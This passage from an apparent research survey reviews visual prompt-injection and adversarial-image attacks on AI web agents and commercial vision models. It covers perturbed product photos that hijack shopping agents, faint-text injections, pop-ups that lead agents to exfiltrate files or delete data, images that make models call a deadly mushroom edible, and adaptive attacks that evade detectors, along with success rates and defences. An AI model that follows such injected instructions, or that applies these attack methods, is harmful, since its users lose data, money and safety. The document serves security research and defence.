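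When the attacker's item was visible but irrelevant to the request, the agents chose it 1.8–3.0% of the time. A shopper looking for a lamp would therefore rarely end up with the attacker's kettle, which makes the attack harder to notice.

People might notice the perturbed image themselves. In a user study of a similar attack, *MIRAGE* (2026), 30 participants compared pairs of screenshots and judged which one looked malicious. They chose a pop-up attack over MIRAGE in 52 of 60 comparisons. MIRAGE therefore looked less suspicious than a pop-up, but pop-up attacks are easy to spot.

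### Drawing attention to one product

An attack can also avoid labels altogether. Seip and Hein designed theirs, called PRAC, to change which part of the screenshot the VLM draws on when it makes its choice. As a VLM writes each word, it computes attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to that word. The search perturbs the product photo to increase its share of this attention:

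$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{A(\text{attacker's photo})}{A(\text{whole screenshot})}\right]$$

Here $A$ is the attention from words in the answer to a region, and the average is over positions and competing products. If nearly all the visual information comes from one photo, the VLM is likely to pick the product in that photo, whatever its label or coordinates.

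The main test ran four open models trained for computer use in a mock shop that displayed five products, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The models chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% when its photo was unaltered. An attack aimed directly at the model's written reasoning reached 61.1% with the same budget, and writing "Choose this product" across the photo reached 35.5%.

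PRAC's rate isn't directly comparable with WebMirage's. Seip and Hein read success from the model's output, which had to name the product or give coordinates inside its box. They also included cases in which the model would have chosen the product anyway. If the attack never lost any of those, it changed the choice in

$$\frac{83.7-20.7}{100-20.7} \approx 79\%$$

of the rest.

The PRAC paper's re-run of Chameleon reached 31.1%, still not far above the unaltered photo. The paper attributes this to Chameleon changing the position and all the competitors at every step, which leaves the search without a consistent direction. PRAC keeps the same competitors for a block of steps and then replaces one. But these changes can't be the whole explanation, because WebMirage also draws a new position and new competitors at every step and works well, although with twice the budget.

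### New pages, smaller thumbnails and other models

WebMirage's 91.9% was measured on page arrangements used during optimisation. In a separate test, the attacker's item appeared in a different slot or alongside different competing items. The table gives averages over the five VLMs with SeeAct.

| Type of site | WebMirage, seen pages | WebMirage, unseen pages | Chameleon, unseen pages |
|---|---|---|---|
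| Retail | 93.8% | 91.0% | 5.9% |
| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 8.2% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The losses are small, as expected for an attack optimised over rearranged pages. A stricter test used retail pages with exactly four suitable products. The rate was 91.4% when all three competitors were replaced with unseen ones, 85.6% when the attacker's item was moved three times and the competitors stayed the same, and 80.0% with both kinds of change. Rewording the user's request in 30 ways lowered the rate by about 4 points. All these tests used a website that the attack had been optimised on, and the optimisation never varied the parts of the page outside the product slots.

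The attack succeeded least often on the home services site, and Han and colleagues cite the smaller thumbnails there. Requests on that site also tend to concern facts that a photo can't show, such as a babysitter's experience. In the size test mentioned earlier, success fell to 62.8% for pictures filling 2% of the screenshot but was still 85.3% at 5%. On a 1920×1080 screen, 2% is a square of about 204 pixels a side, so the 62.8% figure may be the most relevant to a crowded product grid. The researchers optimised each image for the size at which they tested it, so an attacker who guesses the display size wrongly could do worse.

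Text next to the picture can also weaken an attack. In a simulated test with CLIP-based perturbations, Wu and colleagues found that a small image succeeded 29% of the time by itself but 13% when text described the original picture. Products in a shop nearly always have such a description. Seip and Hein also tested a harder page, an imitation of Airbnb with eight listings, smaller pictures, and prices and ratings for the model to weigh. PRAC's average fell to 50.5%, with results from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL.

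Changing the model lowers an attack's success rate far more than changing the page does, unless the new model is closely related to the old one. WebMirage images had success rates of 81–94% on newer versions of the VLM they were made for or on related models, but 5–24% on unrelated VLMs. Chameleon never transferred to or from LLaVA, the only model in its tests from a different family.

PRAC tested its attack on four fine-tuned models. On three, the success rate stayed within 3 points of the rate on the original model. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, it fell from 94.4% to 57.8% with prompts that asked for reasoning, and from 80.8% to 35.0% with prompts that asked only for an action. Optimising one photo for three models at once lowered the success rate by 5 to 24 points on each. On two closed models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the results stayed within a few points of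 those for an unaltered photo. A company that builds a shopping agent on an open model therefore inherits most of the risk, while these attacks so far pose no threat to users of the closed models tested.

### Defences and what they cost

Han and colleagues tested WebMirage against three defences built for agents and several ways of cleaning up images. They cleaned up every product picture on the page. The success rate for ordinary tasks starts at 100% because they kept only tasks that the agents could do.

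| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| WebSentinel | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency check | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The agent-level defences check for features that WebMirage doesn't rely on. WebSentinel searches the page's text for injected instructions, but WebMirage adds none. The consistency check captions each image separately and compares the captions with the agent's interpretation. It cut the success rate of VWA-Adv's captioner attack to nearly zero, but WebMirage doesn't depend on a false caption.

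WebGuard judges whether a planned action is risky. The desktop-attack researchers proposed a similar check, which might work against a terminal command. But when a user has asked for a kettle, clicking on one doesn't look risky. In the Chameleon tests, where the hijacked agent tried to open an unrelated website, a second model that checked each action lowered the attack's success rate from 43.8% to 36.4% in one case, but it also blocked some harmless actions. Seip and Hein did little better with a prompt asking the model to reflect on its choice. Their best result was on Qwen3-VL, where PRAC's success rate fell from 93.3% to 66.6%.

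Compression and blur helped more, and slight blur did so without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. But WebMirage's search had not accounted for either defense. Seip and Hein found that both substantially weakened PRAC, and that adding JPEG compression to the search restored much of the effectiveness PRAC had lost to compression. The rates in the table therefore probably overstate the protection these defenses provide.

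Zhang and colleagues report that noise of 8/255 had a much larger effect on Chameleon than on WebMirage. On copies of the social media site RedNote, it cut Chameleon's success rate from 60.8% to 11.8% on one model and from 26.4% to 1.1% on another, even though Chameleon had twice WebMirage's budget. The targets may explain the difference, because Chameleon has to make the model output every character of a web address, while WebMirage needs only a short command. Zhang and colleagues also note that the noise visibly degrades photographs, which sellers probably wouldn't want.

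In one defence designed specifically for WebMirage, the agent's software replaced simple labels such as "A" with random six-character codes that changed at every step, so that a fixed image could not have been trained to produce them. On 630 retail tasks with SeeAct, attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents completed only 15.9% of their ordinary tasks. Most agents could no longer choose products reliably, with or without an attack. With LLaVA-1.5, the attack still succeeded in 11.8% of tasks, slightly more than the 10.8% that the agent completed without an attack. Han and colleagues suggest training VLMs to handle random codes, but an agent that reads the codes better might also be easier to attack.

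## Readable instructions placed on webpages

Perturbed thumbnails rarely worked on a VLM unrelated to the one the attacker had studied. Any model that can read might follow a written instruction, so the attacker needs no gradients and no knowledge of the model. An instruction can also refer to a product by name, so it keeps its meaning when the page is rearranged and the product's label or coordinates change.

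Screenshots have no camera blur, so the main threat to their text's legibility is shrinking. Many webpages set ordinary text at 16 pixels. When a standard-tier Claude model reduces a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1456×819, this text becomes about 12 pixels, just above the 11 pixels that chatbots could read in the informal legibility test.

### Visible, faint and hidden text

A web agent may receive a page as a screenshot, page code, or both. Whether an injection counts as a visual attack depends on where its text appears.

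- Visible text appears in the screenshot and usually in the code too. Anyone looking at the page could read it, but a user who has handed a task to an agent may not be looking.
- Faint text has nearly the same colour as its background. People tend to miss it, but the screenshot still contains it.
- Hidden text exists only in the page code. Its author may have set the font size to zero, placed it outside the visible page or made it fully transparent. An agent that works from screenshots alone never receives it, so it is not a visual attack.

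White text on a white background counts as hidden text because it produces exactly the same pixels as an empty page. If the text is even slightly grey, the pixels differ and a model could in principle read it.

In October 2025, the browser company Brave demonstrated an attack on Comet, a competing AI browser made by Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib describe the attack in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet's assistant lets users take a screenshot of a webpage and ask questions about it. The researchers put instructions into an image in faint light blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the language model without separating it from the user's question. The model then followed the instructions and used its browser tools.

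People recognise letters mainly by differences in brightness, and light blue and yellow can be almost equally bright. Software receives separate red, green and blue values for each pixel, so it can detect a colour difference that people overlook.

In the demonstration, Comet, a browser already available to the public, acted on text its user had not noticed. Chaikin and Sahib give no success rate, and the attack worked only if the user took a screenshot of the right page. They suspect that Comet used separate text-recognition software but could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. If so, the weakness was in how Comet combined the extracted text with the user's question, and a VLM reading the same image directly might have behaved differently.

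In tests, Fellou, another AI browser, partly resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The user only had to ask it to open the attacker's page, because Fellou sent the page's content to its language model without being asked for a summary.

### Five imitation websites

*VPI-BENCH* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 306 attacks, is the most detailed source on success rates. Its team, which is not the one behind SceneTAP, built working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each test, the user gives the agent a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest glasses, and leaves it unsupervised. The attacker's instructions appear in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, in a chat message on Messenger, and in an email on the email service.

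The instructions openly ask for something harmful. In about a quarter of the cases, the attacker wants the agent to change something without permission, for example by editing a file or running a command. In a fifth, the attacker wants it to send them private data, and in more than half, they want both. The test environment contains mock files for the agent to find, so the researchers can follow an attack through to its consequences.

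The tests covered two kinds of agent. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 ran in Anthropic's computer-use software, with access to files and a command line, and were tested on the 72% of cases that need such access. Six models ran in Browser Use, an open-source web agent, and were tested on the other 28%, or about 87 cases. The Browser Use agents could use a Google Drive account but not the local computer.

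Cao and colleagues counted an attack as attempted if the agent began the harmful task and as completed if the agent finished it. Three language models judged each run from its record by majority vote. They agreed with human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage attempted, then the percentage completed, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
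|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Sonnet 3.7 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Computer use, Sonnet 3.5 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| Browser, GPT-4o | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| Browser, Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
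| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Browser, Llama 4 Maverick | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

The browser agents nearly always obeyed the pop-ups. However, the injected text was also in the page code, which these agents can read, so the two computer-use rows are better evidence of how well a purely visual attack works.

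The Messenger and email results may also be more realistic, because anyone can email a stranger, while putting a pop-up on the BBC's website requires an advertising slot or a security breach. The computer-use agents completed 37% to 51% of the attacks on Messenger and email.

Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agents' lower pop-up rates to Anthropic's training against injections and to a protective layer in its software. Sonnet 3.7 appears in both halves of the table, which allows a partial check. On the three sites with pop-ups, it completed far fewer attacks in Anthropic's software than in Browser Use. On email the two rates were almost equal, and on Messenger it completed 46.2% of attacks in Anthropic's software against 16.7% in Browser Use. The harmful tasks also differed between the two settings, so the comparison can't show how much the protective layer contributed.

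### Attempting and completing

An agent that attempts an attack without completing it may lack the skill. GPT-4o attempted 94.7% of the BBC attacks and completed 49.1%. UI-TARS was again susceptible but not capable enough to finish, as in AgentHijack, where it wrote the attacker's command in every trial without causing the intended damage. Such agents could become more dangerous as they improve. An unfinished attack can also do harm, for instance if the agent uploads a private file but fails to delete the original.

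*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on VPI-Bench's browser pop-ups. The model attempted 98.8% of the attacks and completed 35.1%. It succeeded in 59 of 63 runs when the attack required only uploading a file, but in just 1 of 108 when it also had to delete or edit a file afterwards.

A model can fail to complete an attack without refusing it. Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognised the attack in 64.4% of the Booking cases, compared with 16.7% for the newer Sonnet 3.7. In the email cases, each model recognised fewer than 16% of the attacks.

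One reason may be that a harmful request in an email resembles the work the agent is already doing. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.7% of the email attacks when the user asked it to reply to messages, but 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. The 56.7% in the table is the average of the two, so a benchmark with more summarising tasks would have made the same model look much safer.

Whether the agent saw the injection early or late in its task made no consistent difference. Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones. A warning in the system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of model and platform and raised them for others.

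### Plain text against an optimised image

Someone watching the screen could easily notice readable instructions. *MIRAGE* tests a less noticeable method, which its title calls visual prompt injection even though the image contains no readable instruction. An image generator redraws an advertisement or product picture to steer the model's next action, and a further perturbation changes only the darkest 30% of the picture's pixels, by up to 16/255. The attacker controls a region of about 300×300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280×720 screenshot, and needs white-box access.

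The experiment included two text attacks confined to the same region, making it a rare direct comparison. It used 163 stored webpage screenshots and the SeeAct agent with four open VLMs. An attack succeeded at the first stage if the model's description of its next action closely matched the attacker's, and at the second if the agent also chose the right type of action and the right page element.

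| Attack | Described the attacker's action | Chose the attacker's action and element |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 16.0–22.7% | 3.7–16.0% |
| Instruction to disregard the context | 17.2–35.6% | 4.3–27.0% |
| MIRAGE image | 95.0–98.3% | 70.2–97.2% |

The text attacks did much worse here than in VPI-Bench. The models were smaller and older, the text shared the screen with an otherwise normal page, and the agent had to choose one exact element. People also spotted the text more easily than the MIRAGE image. In the user study mentioned earlier, participants picked the plain instruction as the malicious one in 54 of 60 comparisons with the image, and the instruction to disregard the context in 59 of 60.

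Despite its advantages, MIRAGE took about an hour to compute each image, compared with about a second for a pop-up, and it required the attacker to have the model's weights. The test used stored screenshots, so it didn't measure whether an image would keep working after the page changed. Text is still the obvious choice for attacking a closed model or an agent that nobody is watching.

### Detecting injections in a screenshot

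Many existing detectors read page code, which doesn't help an agent that receives only pixels. A large VLM can inspect every screenshot instead, but this is slow. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang et al., 2026) proposes a faster detector that runs on an ordinary processor and makes two checks before the agent acts.

One check measures how varied the screenshot is. Let $g$ be the strength of the brightness change at each pixel. The score is the variance of $g$ over the whole picture:

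$$\phi = \overline{g^2} - \big(\bar{g}\big)^2$$

SnapGuard's check gives a blank page a score of zero and gives a high score to a page full of photographs, text and buttons, because such a page mixes flat areas with sharp edges. Du and colleagues found that malicious screenshots tended to be unusually smooth. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The check flags anything below 4,450, a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of harmless images.

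SnapGuard's other check is for suspicious wording. Text-recognition software reads the screenshot twice, once as it is and once with the near-white areas inverted. If pale grey text with a value of 230 sits on a white background at 255, inversion turns the background to 0 and leaves the text at 230. The difference grows from 25 to 230, which makes the words much easier to extract. SnapGuard then searches the combined text for requests to click something, enter a password, follow a link or override earlier instructions.

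The test used 2,185 malicious images, covering eight kinds of attack, and 948 harmless ones. SnapGuard detected 66% of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 9% of harmless images. GPT-4o, prompted to look for injections, detected 55% with no false alarms. SnapGuard's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image and GPT-4o took 14.50.

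SnapGuard detected more attacks than GPT-4o overall because it did better on images that contain perturbations rather than words. It caught 75% of perturbed product images and 53% of pages altered by WebInject, while GPT-4o caught 4% and 0%. GPT-4o is slower but did better on the readable instructions covered in this section. It detected 84% to 93% of attacks in pop-ups, malicious forum posts and VPI-Bench pages, while SnapGuard detected 70% to 82%.

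The average false-alarm rate also hides a difference. SnapGuard flagged 4% of harmless pictures with text in them but 14% of harmless screenshots, which are what an agent actually sees. If alarms on different screenshots were independent, a task with ten screenshots would trigger at least one false alarm with probability

$$1 - 0.86^{10} \approx 78\%$$

Screenshots from one task often resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but interruptions could still be frequent.

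### Why a screenshot cannot show where a link leads

A button's wording and its destination are separate parts of the page code, and only the wording appears on the page. Two pages can therefore look identical even if the button on one opens the site's own sign-in page and the button on the other opens an attacker's copy.

This limits any detector that sees only the screenshot. Identical pixels must produce the same verdict, apart from any randomness in the detector. If the detector flags 90% of malicious pages, it will also flag 90% of honest pages that look exactly like them. More training can't remove this trade-off, because the missing information was never in the picture. Computer-use agents have the same difficulty, and page access doesn't necessarily help browser agents. The ones that Zhang and colleagues tested received a list of clickable elements with each element's label and role,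 but not its address. (This team is not the one behind Chameleon.)

The AdaptiveVPI benchmark uses pop-ups that imitate ordinary notices asking the visitor to pass a security check, sign in or grant a permission. None of them states a harmful goal. Clicking the button either starts a download or opens an attacker's page with a sign-in form or a permission request. The benchmark combines six notices, three harmful outcomes and ten imitation websites to make 180 pages for computer-use agents and another 180 for browser agents.

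The benchmark records how far each attack gets. Diversion means the agent reached the attacker's page, and engagement means it clicked or typed there. Compromise means it requested the file, typed into the sign-in form or granted the permission. Any text typed into the form counts as compromise, so a compromise rate of 90% does not mean the agent gave away a working password in 90% of runs.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

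Zhang and colleagues tested 10 defence configurations for computer-use agents and 11 for browser agents, with 540 runs of each. Some defences raise an alarm when a page or a planned action looks suspicious, and others only add warnings or examples to the agent's prompt. WARD is a small VLM trained to recognise malicious pages. DeAction checks whether each planned action fits the user's task. In-Context Defense gives the agent worked examples of cautious behaviour. All the main results come from agents running Qwen3-VL-8B.

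A fixed attacker used the standard pop-ups without knowing the defence. An adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and could test up to ten versions of a page against it, but had no access to its weights. The table gives the share of runs that ended in compromise.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
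| None | 89.3% | not reported | 92.0% | not reported |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD, two sizes | 87.0–88.7% | 92.0–95.4% | 91.5–92.0% | 96.1–96.3% |
| Simple detectors from WAInjectBench | 89.3% | 94.3–95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9–96.9% |
| Three warning prompts | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% |

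The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent, but most of the defences had already failed against the fixed attacker, so these averages are a poor measure of what adaptation adds. Adaptation had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, which stopped most of the fixed attacks but only about a fifth of the adaptive ones. The WAInjectBench detectors had raised no alarms on the fixed pages, so there was no detection to evade, yet success against them still rose by 4 to 7 points. That rise probably comes from finding more persuasive pages, as does some of the increase against the other defences.

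The type of attack mattered as much as the attacker's knowledge. On VPI-Bench's openly malicious pop-ups, WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction all reduced the browser agent's compromise rate from 35.1% to zero. On the ordinary-looking notices, the compromise rate was 87.0% even with the larger version of WARD. Success against explicit commands is therefore weak evidence that a defense will stop a notice whose harm lies in its link.

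On clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner, DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 browser-agent runs and 5 of 60 computer-use runs. The other detectors raised none.

Retraining a detector produced the same conflict. After Zhang and colleagues trained WARD on their attack pages, the compromise rate fell to zero for both agents, but false alarms on legitimate notices in the same style rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and to 76.7% for browser agents. One would expect roughly this result if the detector had no access to a button's destination and learned to flag the notice itself. But WARD can also use page code, so the missing address may not fully explain the result in the browser setting. Zhang and colleagues did not test the retrained version against an adaptive attacker.

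Pages that had fooled Qwen3-VL-8B also worked unchanged on two other open models. Browser and computer-use agents were compromised at average rates of 84.1% and 92.2% when running Gemma 4 12B, and 94.7% and 83.9% when running Muse Glimmer 30B. WebMirage's perturbed images succeeded only 5–24% of the time on unrelated VLMs. This gap suggests that attackers need to know much less about the target model when they use readable text, though the benchmark included no commercial models.

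Both research groups' results suggest a need for checks outside the VLM. When an agent clicks a link, the browser has the address and could compare it with sites the user trusts. Cao and colleagues suggest that operating systems distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and require extra confirmation before an agent deletes files or changes the system. They did not test this.

### Injections on live websites

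Attackers have already put instructions for AI systems on public websites, mostly in page code. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases in detail. The attackers wanted AI systems to, for example, buy running shoes, send $5,000 through a payment service, delete a database or call a job candidate extremely qualified.

Only two of the twelve used visible text. One was in the footer of a site impersonating a betting company and promoted it as trustworthy. The other was in the footer of a personal website and asked for company contact details. An agent would have to scroll to the bottom of the page to capture either of them in a screenshot. The other ten relied on the page's code or scripts:

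- Four used styling rules that stop the browser from displaying the text.
- Four made the text transparent, shrank it to nothing or moved it off the screen, in some cases combining these methods.
- One put the text in the page's metadata, and one delivered it through a script.

Visible text accounted for 37.8% of delivery methods across all of Unit 42's detections, a larger share than in the twelve cases. This text could reach an agent through either route, and the figures don't show which one any AI system used.

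A page found earlier, which sold "military glasses", came closer to a visual attack. It contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertisement checker approve the page. Most were hidden in code, but one displayed its text as graphics, which some automated systems can read with text recognition. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an advertisement checker in use.

Other security companies report similar methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler found. One was a payment scam posing as software documentation, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. Both used styling to hide the instructions from people, so they too relied on page code.

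Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injections. Its Gemini model sorted the matches, and people reviewed the results. Most were pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or recommendations, or requests that AI systems stay away. The few that tried to steal data or delete files were unsophisticated. Detections it classed as malicious rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base.

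Google searched for matching words in page text and source code, so it would have missed an instruction inside an image, like the one Brave used against Comet. The archive it searched left out most social media. These limits may partly explain why Google found few visual injections. Attackers also have little reason to use images while many AI systems still read page code, where a single styling rule can hide text.

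## Perturbed images posted online and shown to commercial models

People on social media often ask an assistant about pictures in posts. Users of X, for example, can ask xAI's assistant Grok whether a photo is genuine. If an attacker wrote instructions across the photo to get a false answer, other readers would notice them. A perturbation avoids that problem, but it has to work on a commercial model whose weights the attacker can't inspect.

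In May 2026, four researchers at ETH Zurich reported in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that such perturbations mislead several commercial models. They deliberately used no new technique, and computed the perturbations on public CLIP models with ordinary projected gradient descent.

### Why a false picture differs from a false order

The attacker chooses a source picture, which people will see, and a target, which the model should respond to as if it were the picture. The search then looks for an image $x$ that stays close to the source but that the encoders represent like the target:

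$$\max_{x}\; \sum_{i} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x),\, f_i(x_{\text{target}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{\text{source}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Each $f_i$ is the vision encoder of one public model, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The target can also be a phrase, because CLIP maps text and images into the same vector space. The formula doesn't include a question or an answer, whereas the attacks on computer-use agents aimed to produce an exact output string.

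In one example, the source was a photo of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, and the target was an edible oyster mushroom. Grok confirmed that the mushroom was safe to eat, as an oyster mushroom would be. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the request appears harmless. Unlike a jailbreak, which gets a model to break its safety rules, this attack doesn't have to overcome that training. Nor does it have to override the user's request, as a hidden command does.

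The ETH researchers plan each attack by assuming complete control over what the model perceives. Even with that control, no picture would make an honest model with access to the news announce that a living celebrity had died. The researchers therefore split the false claim between a headline and the model's answer. Readers saw a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, while Grok perceived a portrait of Elon Musk and was asked only who it was. Grok identified the portrait correctly, but beside the headline its answer implied that Musk had died. This attack works only if the attacker also writes the question.

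The researchers argue that these attacks transfer because different models represent pictures in similar ways. To see what a perturbation contains, they started the search from random noise and aimed it at a phrase about Musk smoking. The resulting image contained a smoking figure and fragments of the words. If ordinary perturbations also contain faint pieces of their target, they should depend less on exact combinations of pixel values than the refined attacks of 2016 seemed to.

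### Results on six production models

Most of the ETH tests used a budget of ε = 8/255 and 15,000 search steps. Two of the seven case studies give rates for individual VLMs answering questions.

In the first experiment, the researchers perturbed eight photographs of well-documented historical events toward the words "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each photo was authentic, for a total of 40 answers per model. An attack succeeded if the model called the event fake. In the second experiment, they perturbed a photo of each of ten celebrities toward each of the other nine, producing 90 images, and asked the models who was shown. They left GPT-5.4 and Claude out of this experiment because both decline to identify people.

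| Model | Called the event fake | Named the intended celebrity | Did not name the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini* | 100.0% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |

*Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the historical photos, Gemini 3.1 Pro for the celebrities.

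The models may have answered "fake" simply because they noticed visible noise in the altered photos, rather than because of the target phrase. In another test, the researchers showed three models a portrait beside its perturbed copy and asked which one was manipulated. All three identified the copy by its visible noise. The results include no answers for the original photos or for photos with random noise, so they don't show how much the target phrase contributed.

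The last column of the table needs a similar control. It counts every answer that didn't give the right name, even if the model couldn't have named the person from the original photo. The targeted rate in the middle column is stronger evidence, since a model would rarely mistake a celebrity for the specific target by accident. At ε = 4/255, this rate was near zero for all four models.

In the content-moderation tests, image generators that had refused every original picture accepted 70% to 100% of the perturbed ones. Each rate is based on 50 or 100 pictures. The paper's headline range of 22–100% combines two different definitions of success, because the low end comes from the celebrity test on Gemini (20 of 90 images) and the high end comes from the best result in these moderation tests.

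The other case studies are demonstrations on a few images:

- A photo of an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, perturbed toward a prenatal supplement, led five of the six models to call the drug safe in pregnancy in all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.
- Every model tested recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one until the researchers perturbed the photo of the cheaper watch toward a Rolex. All of them then chose the cheaper watch.
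- When the researchers perturbed a photo of an Apple Watch toward a toy made of candy, most models switched to a competitor. This took only ε = 4/255, perhaps because making a product less attractive is easier than turning one face into another.

Visible text made the attack much harder. For the drug photo, which showed a labelled package, the researchers had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255. In screenshots of news articles, perturbing only the photograph failed on every model, and the photograph is all that someone controls when they upload it to a page others have written. Perturbing the whole screenshot, including the text, led five of six models to name Musk as the subject of an actor's obituary in every attempt, although the headline named the actor. The attack failed on another altered article when the question directed the model to the article's text.

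The ETH researchers call their rates strict lower bounds because a real attacker could test many pictures privately and post only those that work. That is reasonable for an attacker who can send the model an exact file, but if a platform processes the image first, the rate could be lower than the one they measured.

### Why success rates disagree

In March 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduced M-Attack and reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. That figure is the best known in this field, but it is out of date. At each step, M-Attack crops a random part of the image, enlarges it and moves it toward the target, so that pieces of the target build up in many overlapping regions.

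Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran M-Attack on newer models and compared it with their own method, FRA-Attack. They used 1,000 random pairs of source and target pictures and a budget of 16/255. The model under attack described both the perturbed image and the target, and GPT-4o scored the similarity $s$ of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The success rate is the share of the $n$ pairs that score above a threshold $\tau$:

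$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s_i > \tau\big]$$

In the scoring instructions, a score of 0.3 to 0.5 means related but not highly similar, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 1.0 means nearly identical in meaning. The main results use a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | M-Attack, above 0.5 | FRA-Attack, above 0.3 | FRA-Attack, above 0.5 | FRA-Attack, above 0.7 | FRA-Attack, above 0.9 |
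|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |

The same images fool Claude Opus 4.6 in 94% or 12% of cases, depending on how close the description has to be. Scoring explains only part of M-Attack's decline since 2025, because even at the lenient threshold of 0.3, the attack succeeded just 55.4% of the time on GPT-5.4.

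The right threshold depends on what the attacker wants. A seller may only need the description to give the general impression of an expensive watch, while someone spreading a rumour needs it to match one particular face. The 0.9 threshold may also be too strict, because two descriptions of the same picture can differ in detail. Uploading the target image itself and comparing two descriptions of it would show the highest rate any attack could reach, but Yuan and colleagues report no such test.

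The four weakest comparison attacks, all older methods tested on 100 pairs, give a rough idea of the lowest success rate to expect. At the 0.5 threshold, they succeeded at most 1% of the time on the closed models but 9% to 16% of the time on Gemma 3, an open model. At the 0.3 threshold, they reached 54% to 68% on Gemma 3. Since these methods failed nearly everywhere else, much of their apparent success on Gemma 3 probably has nothing to do with the attacks. FRA-Attack's 28.0% on Gemma 3 therefore probably overstates its effect.

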